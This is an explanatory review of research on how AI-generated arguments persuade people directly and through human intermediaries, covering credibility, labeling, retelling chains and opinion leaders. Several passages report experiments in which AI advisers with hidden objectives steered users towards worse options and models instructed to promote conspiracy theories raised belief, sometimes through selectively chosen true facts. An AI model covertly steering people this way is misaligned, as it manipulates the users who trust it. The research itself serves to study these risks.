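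The effects could also extend beyond the original subject, because beliefs are connected. The paper uses a psychological model in which beliefs, evidence and ideas about what other people think form a network. A change to a central belief affects the beliefs most closely tied to it. A doctor who comes to see wood smoke as a major cause of childhood asthma may also start giving different advice about fireplaces, garden bonfires and where to buy a house, although he never asked the AI about them.

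The paper's distinction between belief offloading and ordinary testimony is less convincing. It argues that a human source passes on a belief someone already holds, while an AI generates and frames one that the person wouldn't have produced alone. But good human consultants also generate and frame beliefs that their clients wouldn't have reached by themselves.

### Why analysts followed and voters barely moved

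The analysts followed their AI agent on most decisions, while eight weeks of occasional hidden persuasion barely moved voters' views on basic income. These results don't show that experts are easier to persuade than voters, because the two experiments measured different things and their participants used AI for different purposes.

Each analyst had to choose between two methods. An analyst who saw little difference between them would need only a slight push to pick the one the agent recommended, and the trial would count this as complete agreement. The same push would move a voter only a few points on a 100-point scale. A large effect on choices can therefore come from a small change in belief, so part of the gap between the experiments may be due to how researchers measured the outcome.

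The choices also had little to do with the analysts' values. Few people have personal or social reasons to prefer yield per hectare or to weight farms equally, whereas opinions about basic income can involve fairness, work and party politics. In the farming trial, the agent's direct influence was weakest on whether to keep the service, which was the question most like a policy question. But low personal stakes can't be the whole explanation, because the writing assistants did shift attitudes on political issues.

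Unlike the voters, the people using the assistants and the coding agent wanted help with the task that the lean concerned, and this may matter more than their expertise. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an option that the researchers had designed to be worse. These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, yet at least three quarters of the people who used them still called them helpful. So the preferences of people without special expertise can also shift substantially when they have asked for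 advice on a decision.

Expertise might still offer some protection. In the farming trial, how far analysts followed the agent did not reliably vary with their experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI, but a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a modest difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) is more encouraging. It studied 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science, who thought aloud while using the same AI agent on a company's hiring test. Participants who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, even if this meant finishing less.

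The two findings are compatible. Scrutiny helps experts find invalid work, but the agent in the farming trial argued for valid options, so an expert could have checked every line of its analysis and found nothing to reject. To notice that the agent favored one option, the analysts would have had to ask how the results would look under the other. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

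Experts were open to this kind of influence long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed price affected their judgment as much as it affected undergraduates'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. The first figure or proposal a person hears pulls their later judgments towards it. A coding agent that makes the first proposal supplies both an anchor and reasons for keeping to it.

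Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first would at least let analysts see when the agent had changed their minds. But it may not prevent the change, because analysts who had already taken a side often gave it up.

This suggests that a model would influence how the doctor studies the stove ban more than whether he likes bans. He may have firm opinions about what governments should forbid, but probably none about whether to judge smoke by its yearly average or by its level on the worst winter evenings. If the model recommends one measure and explains why, he has little reason to object, and he may base his opinion of the ban on the figures it gives him.

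## Whether a trusted human messenger makes a message more persuasive

A doctor who has adopted a model's view of the stove ban can repeat it to patients who trust him. Psychologists were studying how much a speaker's identity adds to an argument's persuasiveness long before chatbots existed. In the best-known early experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), people read the same articles attributed to different sources.

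Yale undergraduates taking a history course first answered what looked like a national opinion survey. Five days later they read a booklet of four articles on current controversies, each ending with the name of its author or publication. Every article had two versions, which drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts. The researchers attributed each version to a trusted source for some students and to a distrusted one for others, and each student read two articles attributed to trusted sources and two attributed to distrusted ones. The students' own ratings of the sources matched the researchers' choices. For example, about 94% rated as trustworthy Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, compared with about 1% for the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

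The table shows the net change in opinion, which is the share of readers who moved towards the article's position minus the share who moved away from it.

| Topic | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without a prescription | A medical journal | 22.6% | A mass-market picture magazine | 13.3% |
| Whether an atomic submarine was feasible | Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda* | 0.0% |
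| Whether the steel industry caused the steel shortage | A planning board's bulletin | 22.9% | A right-wing columnist | −3.8% |
| Whether television would close cinemas | *Fortune* magazine | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |

On average, the trusted sources produced a net change of 23.0% and the distrusted ones 6.6%. Students answered 84% of the factual quiz questions correctly for the trusted sources and 82% for the distrusted ones, so they had understood the distrusted articles but were less willing to believe them.

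Four weeks later the students answered the same questions again. The net change had fallen to about 12% for the trusted sources and risen to about 14% for the distrusted ones, so the advantage of a trusted name had disappeared.

The main analysis includes only 61 students, who had to read whatever the researchers gave them. Outside a classroom, trust also affects whether people listen at all. Hovland and Weiss pointed out another limit, which matters more for indirect persuasion. Every article carried either a trusted or a distrusted name, so the experiment couldn't show whether trusted names made the articles more persuasive or distrusted names made them less persuasive. If most of the effect came from distrusted names, a doctor would make an AI's argument more persuasive mainly to patients who would have distrusted the AI.

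### When credibility matters

A source can be expert or trustworthy without being both. A heat-pump salesman may know more about wood smoke than anyone else in town, but he profits if the ban passes. The resident's neighbour has nothing to gain and knows nothing about wood smoke. Her doctor is both expert and trustworthy when he talks about asthma, but on heating bills he is only trustworthy. She may think that the model knows a great deal and still wonder whose interests it serves.

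Psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model describes when such judgments should affect persuasion. Elaboration means thinking a message through, which requires the ability and motivation to evaluate its arguments. People with both respond mainly to the quality of the arguments, while people who lack either rely on something easier to judge, such as the speaker's credibility. The model also predicts that opinions based on careful thought last longer.

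The resident is highly motivated because her son has a cough, but she can't assess a study of particulate pollution, so the model predicts that her doctor's standing will matter a lot to her. It should also matter to a neighbour who could follow the study but doesn't care about the vote. It should matter less to a retired air-quality engineer who has an asthmatic child and would want to see the doctor's figures.

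A trusted source's advantage can later disappear, which researchers have studied as the sleeper effect. The term comes from work on American soldiers in the Second World War, whose opinions had moved further towards an army film's message nine weeks after they saw it than five days after. The proposed explanation was that people first discount a message because they distrust its source, and later remember the message without connecting it to the source.

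*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 datasets in which people received a message along with a reason to doubt it, such as a source with low credibility. Their agreement with the message rose by 0.08 standard deviations between the first test and a later one. But agreement rose just as much among people who had received no message, so the doubted messages had not become more persuasive. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations, so the gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrowed mainly because trusted sources became less persuasive.

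Agreement did rise later, by 0.25 standard deviations, when people were able and motivated to think about a message and learned of the reason to doubt it only afterwards. In *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) describe this delayed increase, the sleeper effect, as "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". In their experiments it appeared mostly when people learned of the reason for doubt after the message. Their explanation was that the doubt wore off faster than the arguments people had already absorbed.

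This makes the sleeper effect a less likely way for a chatbot to influence a doctor who distrusts it. He could in principle dismiss its summary, forget where he read it and come to believe it. But he knows he is using a chatbot before he starts reading, and the effect rarely appears when people know the source first. The conditions are closer to those that produce the effect when a patient hears the doctor's case for the ban and only later learns that it came from an AI.

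Kumkale and Albarracín's review also helps to settle what the Yale experiment left open. Messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than messages with no named source, possibly because readers assumed that an unnamed source was credible. Messages from distrusted sources were less persuasive than those with no named source. This pattern suggests that distrust reduces persuasion more than trust increases it, although most of the participants were university students in laboratories or classrooms.

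If the same holds for AI, a human messenger should help most where listeners distrust AI, can't judge the argument, or don't care enough to try. The messenger's added effect should shrink over the following weeks. It may last longer if something reminds listeners who made the argument. If it was their family doctor, each later visit is a reminder. Hovland and Weiss likewise expected no sleeper effect when a source and a position are so closely linked that thinking of one brings the other to mind.

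### The same words from an AI or a person

The simplest way to test these predictions is to give everyone the same AI-written text and vary who they think wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, did this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had. The rest were not told who wrote it.

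The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The human label did about 1 point better than the AI label (95% confidence interval: −0.8 to 2.9 points), and the AI label did as well as no label. The labels also didn't measurably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. But the messages raised older participants' support less when the label named an AI than when it named a human.

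The label made no more difference to people who knew little about the policy than to those who knew more. The elaboration likelihood model might have led one to expect the label to matter more, because the researchers had chosen obscure policies on which few people had firm views, and participants had no particular reason to study the arguments closely. One explanation is that both labels attributed the message to an expert, so participants had no reason to doubt either. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest human advantage. Among participants who believed their label, the estimated advantage was 1.8 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

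Conversations have given a similar result. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. They told half the participants they were talking to an AI and the other half they were talking to an expert. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and in the other beliefs by about 5, and neither drop depended on the label. When participants in the expert group commented on the conversation afterwards, 45% clearly described a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

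A likely reason is that most of the persuasion came from the facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) started with an AI that reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 10.9 points and changed one feature at a time. When they told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, it still reduced belief by 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference either. But when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it reduced belief by only 3.8 points. The comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so how people saw the AI may still have had a smaller effect.

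In studies by Tomaino and Jung, described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants argued back less and changed their minds more when they thought they were chatting with an AI rather than another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial position on a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening.

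The researchers trace this to a belief that AI is hard to persuade. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it had no real opinions. They saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were more open to its arguments because they had fewer objections.

Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports related experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants read arguments against their own position on a policy, identical except for whether they were attributed to a person or an AI. Participants were more receptive to the arguments attributed to AI, more willing to share them, and less hostile towards the other side. They also considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. These results concern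 openness, not changes of opinion, so they don't contradict the finding that labels barely affect persuasion. But the greater willingness to share suggests that, in indirect persuasion, an intermediary might pass on an opposing argument more readily if it came from an AI than from a political opponent.

Other studies found that people prefer human authors. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one in which people liked AI-written vaccine messages less when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a health authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control. In another, people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, especially compared with arguments they thought a human expert had written. But people can still be persuaded by a message they dislike. In a third study, people thought a source was less competent when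 it was labeled as an AI, but they were no less willing to use its advice.

None of this supports the idea that human messengers are generally more persuasive. Boissin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) that also found no consistent difference between human and AI sources in how they affect attitudes and behaviour.

### When listeners distrust the AI

A human label did make messages more persuasive in an experiment with people who had more reason than most to be suspicious. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited American and British adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had a chatbot argue with each of them against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student,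 a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human labels plausible, the researchers delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

Belief fell by about 7 points when participants knew that the chatbot was an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a person. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine. But participants found the AI less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. The supposed humans had little or no medical expertise, and all three descriptions of them worked about equally well. So the advantage probably came from perceived trustworthiness rather than expertise.

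The size of the advantage is less certain because the researchers excluded 87 people in the human-label group who doubted that they were talking to a human, but made no equivalent exclusion in the AI-label group. The excluded people may have been harder to persuade in general. If they had been included, and on the pessimistic assumption that none of them changed their minds at all, the average fall in the human-label group would have been about 9 points, and most of its lead would have disappeared.

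Suspicion of political bias has a clearer effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control is beneficial. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other party.

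Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Warned participants wrote more and argued back more than unwarned ones, the reverse of how people treated the supposed AI in Tomaino's studies. Perhaps people see little point in arguing with a machine until they suspect it is arguing for the other side.

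These figures give a rough idea of how much persuasive effect a trusted intermediary could restore. Suppose a patient has heard that ChatGPT is biased against her party but doesn't suspect her doctor of the same bias. If he delivered the whole argument as well as the AI did, and her lack of suspicion was his only advantage, he would recover the missing 0.34 points. The argument would then be about 40% more effective coming from him than from the suspected AI. That gain would be useful to someone trying to persuade her, but it isn't enormous, and the doctor could easily lose it by leaving out half the argument.

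General distrust of AI seems to matter too. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments in which 2,594 people rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before talking to a chatbot. For each additional point of trust, conspiracy belief fell by about 2 points more. But even among people with fairly low trust, it fell by 10.7 points more than in a control group. Evidently, AI can still directly persuade most people who distrust it, as long as they are willing to talk to it. The experiments don't include people who would refuse, and a human messenger may be the only way to persuade them.

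Appearing with a person may also make an AI seem more credible. USC Marshall's *Why AI Influencers Work Better with a Human Friend* describes research led by Luca Cascio Rizzo, which found that an AI influencer, a computer-generated personality with a social media following, seems more human, trustworthy, engaging and persuasive when it appears with a real person. The person lends the AI credibility, but the AI still delivers its own message, so any persuasion is direct. The finding that the influencer seems more persuasive also doesn't necessarily mean that it changed more minds.

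The experiments fit the prediction about distrust better than the predictions from the elaboration likelihood model. People reading about obscure policies, who had little at stake, barely responded to the label, while people arguing about a pandemic they had lived through did respond. The simplest reading of the model predicts the opposite. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people who care about a subject may treat the source as one more piece of evidence. The two experiments also differed in participants, format and date, and attitudes to AI may have become more negative in between, so this comparison is only suggestive.

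The prediction that a human messenger's advantage would fade remains largely untested for AI. The experiments on AI-written policy messages, "expert" chatbots, COVID-19 and political bias all measured opinions immediately after the message or conversation. If Hovland and Weiss had measured opinions only at that point, they would have reported a large, simple advantage for trusted sources.

### Strangers and people the listener knows

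In nearly all of these experiments, the supposed human was a stranger. Participants were told only that a policy expert had written the message, or that they were chatting with an expert, a student or another participant. Such a label can change what people assume about a source's expertise and motives, but it can't reproduce the trust someone has in a doctor who has advised them for ten years and correctly diagnosed their son's last illness.

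The patient can judge her doctor's reliability from their history together, whereas a participant in a label experiment has to guess it from a job title. The doctor also knows which parts of the subject concern her. She may be reluctant to disagree with someone whose help she will need again, so she might agree aloud without changing her mind. Tomaino's explanation could even apply to the doctor, since patients who think his opinion is as fixed as an AI's may not bother to argue with it.

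People might also trust a source more if someone they know and respect recommends it, for example if the doctor told a patient which chatbot to consult. The label experiments didn't test this, because nobody the participants knew had recommended the message or the chatbot to them.

People the listener trusts may also hold the belief that a message is trying to change. Costello and colleagues asked participants how many of their friends and family had said they agreed with the conspiracy theory. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement, the AI still reduced belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did. The average for all participants was about 13 points, but the researchers found no reliable relationship between agreement among friends and the size of the effect. Evidently, an AI can still persuade people whose friends share their belief, but the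 study didn't test how those participants would have responded if a friend had made the AI's case.

A direct test would need real doctors or friends to deliver the same argument that other participants received from an AI. The label experiments isolated the effect of the source by keeping the words identical. But this also gave the supposed humans an unrealistic advantage, because each had an AI's memory for facts and its ability to answer every objection at length.

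## What survives when people retell an AI's argument

A doctor who has read a model's case for the stove ban will tell his patients what he remembers in his own words, and perhaps add points that weren't in the original. Researchers study such changes with transmission chains, in which one person reads some material and tells a second person about it, the second tells a third, and so on. The researchers record each retelling and count what people leave out, change and add.

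Two studies of how people retell information started from news articles, not AI output. They still apply to the third link in indirect persuasion, passing the argument on, because a doctor forgets and simplifies what he reads whether a journalist or a model wrote it.

### What people drop and what they keep

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied 15 chains of about ten people each. Participants discussed triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute. Almost none of them had heard of it. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views of its benefits and harms, then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then discussed it with the third, and so on.

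The researchers found 61 separate pieces of information in the recorded conversations. In a chain they describe as typical, 30 pieces came up in the first conversation, 13 of those came up again in the second, and only 3 reached the end, all distorted. People further down the chain added 7 new pieces, 2 of which also reached the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest in the first retellings. After that, each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step. A view that passes only from a doctor to his patient therefore skips the later retellings but still goes through the early stage where losses are heaviest.

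The chains also became less alike. In the first conversations, on average 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another. By the tenth, the average was 87%. People in one chain ended up talking about Greenpeace protests, those in another about breastfeeding and those in a third about environmental damage, although all three chains had started from the same articles.

Moussaïd and colleagues separately labelled each sentence as alarming, reassuring or neutral. The curves they fitted imply that by the tenth person about 24% of the alarming statements remained, compared with 11% of the reassuring ones. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to leave out the reassuring statements and play up the alarming ones, while less worried people tended to do the opposite. Listeners then moved towards the tone of what they had heard. The researchers describe this with a simple equation,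 in which every quantity runs from 0 to 1:

new view = old view + 0.45 × (tone of the message − old view)

The tone is the share of non-neutral statements that were alarming. If a listener starts at 0.4 and hears a message with a tone of 0.8, the equation puts their new view at 0.58. The 0.45 is a rough estimate because nobody had a view on triclosan at the start, so the researchers had to use participants' opinions about chemicals in food and cosmetics instead.

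Much of the slant that travelled down these chains came from the speakers themselves, so an AI's slant wouldn't necessarily outlast its facts. In the researchers' simulations, the original message eventually had almost no influence on anyone's opinion, and it could even strengthen the view it argued against. The articles were mixed, so the experiment didn't test a deliberately one-sided message. A model's lean could plausibly survive one retelling by a doctor who has adopted it. After several more retellings by his patients and their neighbours, the message would probably reflect what the town already thought about wood-burning stoves.

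A single retelling can remove a message's effect on opinion. *Learning about politics from others gives you less information* (Carlson, 2019) describes two experiments on political news. About 65% of Americans said in 2014 that they got such news by word of mouth. In the first experiment, participants read a Reuters article about the US economy in early 2017 and wrote a message telling someone else about it. Their messages were much shorter and less precise than the article. Republicans also described the economy more favourably than Democrats did, shortly after a Republican president had taken office.

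In the second experiment, a nationally representative sample read either the article or one of these messages. Those who read a message did worse on a quiz about the facts. The article made people think the economy was doing worse, but the messages didn't change their opinions. The messages may have contained too little to persuade anyone, or the favourable and unfavourable ones may have persuaded people in opposite directions, so that the effects cancelled out in the average.

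The important exception was when the writer knew more than the reader and supported the same party. These readers learned as much as people who had read the news article. However, *Through the Grapevine* (Carlson, 2019), the paper on the experiments, reports that they still judged the economy differently from people who had read the article. A well-informed intermediary can therefore pass on the facts and still leave the listener with a different impression.

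The resident's doctor might come close to this ideal informant on asthma, if she shares his general outlook. The doctor could also answer her questions, which the writers in the experiment couldn't do. But Carlson points out that people tend to overestimate how much their peers know, so they may choose worse informants than they think. The experiments also covered only one rather dull topic.

### Believing a claim without repeating it

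Someone can also accept an AI's argument and keep quiet about it. The clearest evidence comes from four experiments with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. In the first two experiments, versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved belief by about 12 to 14 points on a 100-point scale in either direction.

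The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and four newer models, added a measure of what participants would tell others. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before the conversation and another after it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share each one publicly. Five language models then scored each post's stance without knowing which side the AI had argued. The researchers counted someone as willing to spread the theory if their post supported it and they rated their likelihood of sharing the post above 50.

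When the AI argued against the theory, the share of participants willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. Arguing for the theory had much less effect on willingness to post, even when it had a large effect on belief. The table shows results for participants whose model had instructions to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Change in willingness to post in support (percentage points) |
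|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

None of the three increases in posting was large enough to rule out chance. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so its conversations are mostly further evidence that debunking changes posts. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did.

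Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing claims that might be false, because sharing a falsehood could damage their reputation. Suppose someone would post that the moon landings happened if they were 60% sure, but would post that NASA faked them only if they were 90% sure. They start out undecided, at 50%. If an AI makes them 70% sure that the landings happened, they will post about it. If it makes them 70% sure that NASA faked them, their belief has moved just as far, but they won't post.

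Changes in people's beliefs were a poor predictor of changes in their posts. The two correlated at 0.41 when the AI promoted the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it, so changes in belief accounted for only about 17% and 12% of the variation in how posts changed. Even among people whose belief had not moved towards the AI's position, debunking affected posts more than promotion did. These people may have found the counterarguments unconvincing but realised that their readers could raise them.

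For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't have anyone publish a post, so no listener read one in a natural setting. The experiment therefore measures what people say they would pass on and can't show whether it would have persuaded anybody. The researchers cite evidence that stated sharing intentions predict real sharing on social media reasonably well. It is less clear whether they also predict what people say to a patient or a friend.

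The doctor risks much less by supporting the stove ban than by claiming that NASA faked the moon landings. Many respectable people support such bans, and he could defend his position if a colleague challenged it. The data analysts who repeated their agent's talking points were also defending a reasonable choice. This suggests that a preference for one of several defensible options would spread more easily than a conspiracy theory, although no experiment has compared the two.

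A model can also mislead people with facts that are safe to repeat. When the researchers in the third experiment told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracy theories still clearly raised belief, by 4.6 points compared with 11.9 without that instruction. It could choose suggestive facts and leave out context that would have weakened the suggestion. A doctor who repeated facts like these about wood smoke would have little reason to fear embarrassment, since anyone who checked them would find them true.

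### A strategy that people kept

Some things people learn from AI survive many retellings. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), 1,155 people played a game that involved making ten moves through a network. Each link they followed gained or lost them points, and they could see only the links leading out of their current position. Taking the best immediate gain each time could earn up to 2,000 points. A better strategy earned 2,650 by accepting three losses of 50 to reach a part of the network where each of the remaining seven moves gained 400.

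People rarely found this strategy because they avoided the early losses. An AI system that learned by trial and error found it in about five minutes, after practising on 1,000 networks. It wasn't a language model and didn't argue for anything.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. All other players were human. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, copied them and then tried the same network themselves. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

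In 9 of the 15 populations that started with machines, people were still using the strategy in the last generation, although no machine had played since the first. The other 6 learned it and then lost it. In the 15 populations without machines, only one of 600 participants discovered it, and four others learned it from that person. Many players in the populations with machines also understood what they were doing. When the researchers asked players to write down their strategy, about 30% to 50% of those in the populations with machines, depending on the generation, described deliberately accepting losses.

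Brinkmann and colleagues identify three conditions for an AI's discovery to have a lasting effect on what people do. It has to be hard for people to find by themselves, people have to be able to learn it and pass it on, and it has to be visibly better, so that they choose to copy it. The last condition mattered a great deal here, as 87% of learners picked the player with the highest score. The second was just as necessary, because in pilot experiments, strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves were too hard for people to learn. Simpler strategies were so easy that people found them without a machine.

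Political opinions usually don't meet the third condition. If a model taught the doctor a less smoky way to light a stove, his neighbours could see the difference and might copy him for years, but they have no score to show whether he is right about the ban. In further simulations, good strategies failed to spread when learners were bad at identifying who was doing well. The experiment is therefore better evidence about useful techniques than about opinions, although teaching someone a useful technique may also make the doctor's opinions more credible.

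### When AI systems retell to each other

The doctor may receive a summary that has already passed through several AI systems, such as one that condensed the original studies and another that wrote a briefing for physicians. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) built chains in which each copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash passed the important parts of a text to a new copy. Each chain had 100 steps, and they ran each one 100 times.

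Of 26 details tracked in a 195-word news article about library renovations, about 9 survived on average, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, and sums of money usually did. Quotations and qualifications such as "likely to increase" tended to disappear within a few steps. If the same happened to a study's finding that wood smoke "may" worsen asthma, the doctor could receive a summary stating that it does.

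The AI's retellings in these chains became more alike, whereas people's retellings diverged as each speaker bent the message towards their own view. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very cautious to absolutely certain, all ended up sounding moderately confident. Emotional posts became calmer, while the human conversations about triclosan had become more alarming. If fifty doctors read summaries from such chains, they might all get much the same few points. Their patients would hear a more varied selection, because each doctor would remember and emphasise different ones.

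The AI chains also kept more of the stronger arguments when a text contained several competing ones about housing or a controversial campus speaker. At the end of the chains, 25% of the key ideas in the stronger arguments remained, compared with 14% in the weaker ones. When a text contained only one argument, its strength made little difference. Arguments for and against each policy survived about equally well, so retelling did not by itself give these texts a consistent political slant.

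Finally, the researchers had people read either an original text or a version that had gone through the whole chain. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the retold version, but the two groups supported the renovations about equally. Participants found the retold texts about sweeteners more credible and convincing than the originals and were more willing to share them, but they were no more willing to use sweeteners. AI retelling may make a message more likely to spread without making it more likely to change what people do.

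The researchers used only one model. Few real messages pass through 100 AI systems in a row, so the early losses are more relevant to ordinary use than the final result.

### Two facts out of twenty

None of these experiments had people retell an AI's argument to someone else and then measured that person's opinion, so we can only infer how much of the AI's persuasive power would reach a listener. There is good reason to expect a substantial loss, because the AI's advantage seems to come largely from making more claims than a person could remember or repeat. In the experiment with social media posts, the AI wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, while a doctor retelling the argument to his patient might say fifty.

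Suppose a model gives the doctor twenty facts about wood smoke and he remembers two. The argument his patient hears would probably keep more than a tenth of its original force. It would keep a tenth if every fact were equally persuasive and their effects added up, but he is likely to remember the facts that impressed him most, and the last few of the twenty may have added little. When researchers told an AI to argue against conspiracy theories without using evidence, it still had about a third of its usual effect. But the doctor may also get one of the two facts wrong, or repeat it in a way that supports what he already thought.

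Short, memorable or useful points should survive retelling better than arguments that depend on many details, so the message that most persuades a doctor may not be the one that most persuades his patients. A careful assessment of twelve studies might convince him completely but leave him with little to tell a patient who asks about the vote. A comparison between the smoke from one stove and the smoke from a number of lorries takes only a sentence. Even if he found it only mildly persuasive, he could repeat it to everyone who asks him about the vote, and they could repeat it to their neighbours.

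## How far opinion leaders spread an idea

The theory that ideas reach most people through a trusted few began with a study of the 1940 US presidential election. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed 2,400 voters in Erie County, Ohio. Interviewers spoke to 600 of them every month from May to November and to the rest twice, recording which media people followed and whether they had changed their minds about how to vote. People discussed the election with those around them more often than they read or listened to political coverage, and the conversations seemed more likely to sway them.

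*The People's Choice* (1944) proposed a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from radio and newspapers to opinion leaders, and from them to people who follow politics less closely. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the theory in *Personal Influence* (1955), using interviews with 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about who and what had influenced their decisions. They concluded that face-to-face conversation had more influence than the media.

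The theory is about opinion leaders' influence on people in their immediate environment, so it covers the resident's doctor but not a newspaper columnist or television presenter.

Neither study was an experiment. The interviews relied on people's own accounts, and friends may vote alike because they were already similar. Critics also objected that much news reaches people directly. In one later study, two thirds of respondents said they had learned of something from the mass media rather than from another person. That doesn't rule out the influence of opinion leaders, because the resident could read about a vote on stoves in the local paper and still ask her doctor what to think about it.

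Another objection is that influence often takes more than two steps and opinion leaders listen to other people too. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) cites a study of word-of-mouth recommendations in which 90% of the chains had more than one step and 38% involved at least four people. These figures leave out recommendations that nobody passed on, so they don't show how common those were.

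### A threshold model

Someone who influences their friends can't necessarily change the opinion of a whole town. Watts and Dodds studied this difference with a threshold model, in which each person switches from one option to another once a large enough share (their threshold) of the people who influence them has switched. The rule suits decisions that people hesitate to make alone, and it has some experimental support. When laboratory participants tried to predict the majority choice of a group of 24, a threshold of one half described their behaviour well.

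Suppose six residents live around a green. Each discusses the stove ban with the neighbour on either side and with the doctor, who talks to all six. Everyone starts opposed to the ban and switches once at least a third of their contacts support it. If an AI convinces the doctor, each resident has one supporter among three contacts, so all six switch. If it convinces a resident instead, her two neighbours switch first, and the doctor and the other residents follow.

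Now suppose that each resident also gets to know the person directly across the green. Each resident then has four contacts, so one supporter makes up only a quarter of them. Nobody else switches, whoever the AI convinces. The doctor still talks to the same six people, but he can no longer change their minds by himself.

Finally, suppose that one of the residents is easier to persuade and will support the ban once a quarter of her contacts do. If the AI convinces one of her three friends around the green, she switches too. The doctor then has two supporters among his six contacts and joins them. Every remaining resident knows the doctor and one of the first two supporters, so they all switch.

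| Contacts around the green | The AI convinces the doctor | The AI convinces one resident |
|---|---|---|
| Three per resident | All seven support the ban | All seven support the ban |
| Four per resident | Only the doctor does | Only that resident does |
| Four per resident, one of them easier to persuade | All seven support the ban | All seven do if the AI convinced one of her three friends, otherwise only that resident does |

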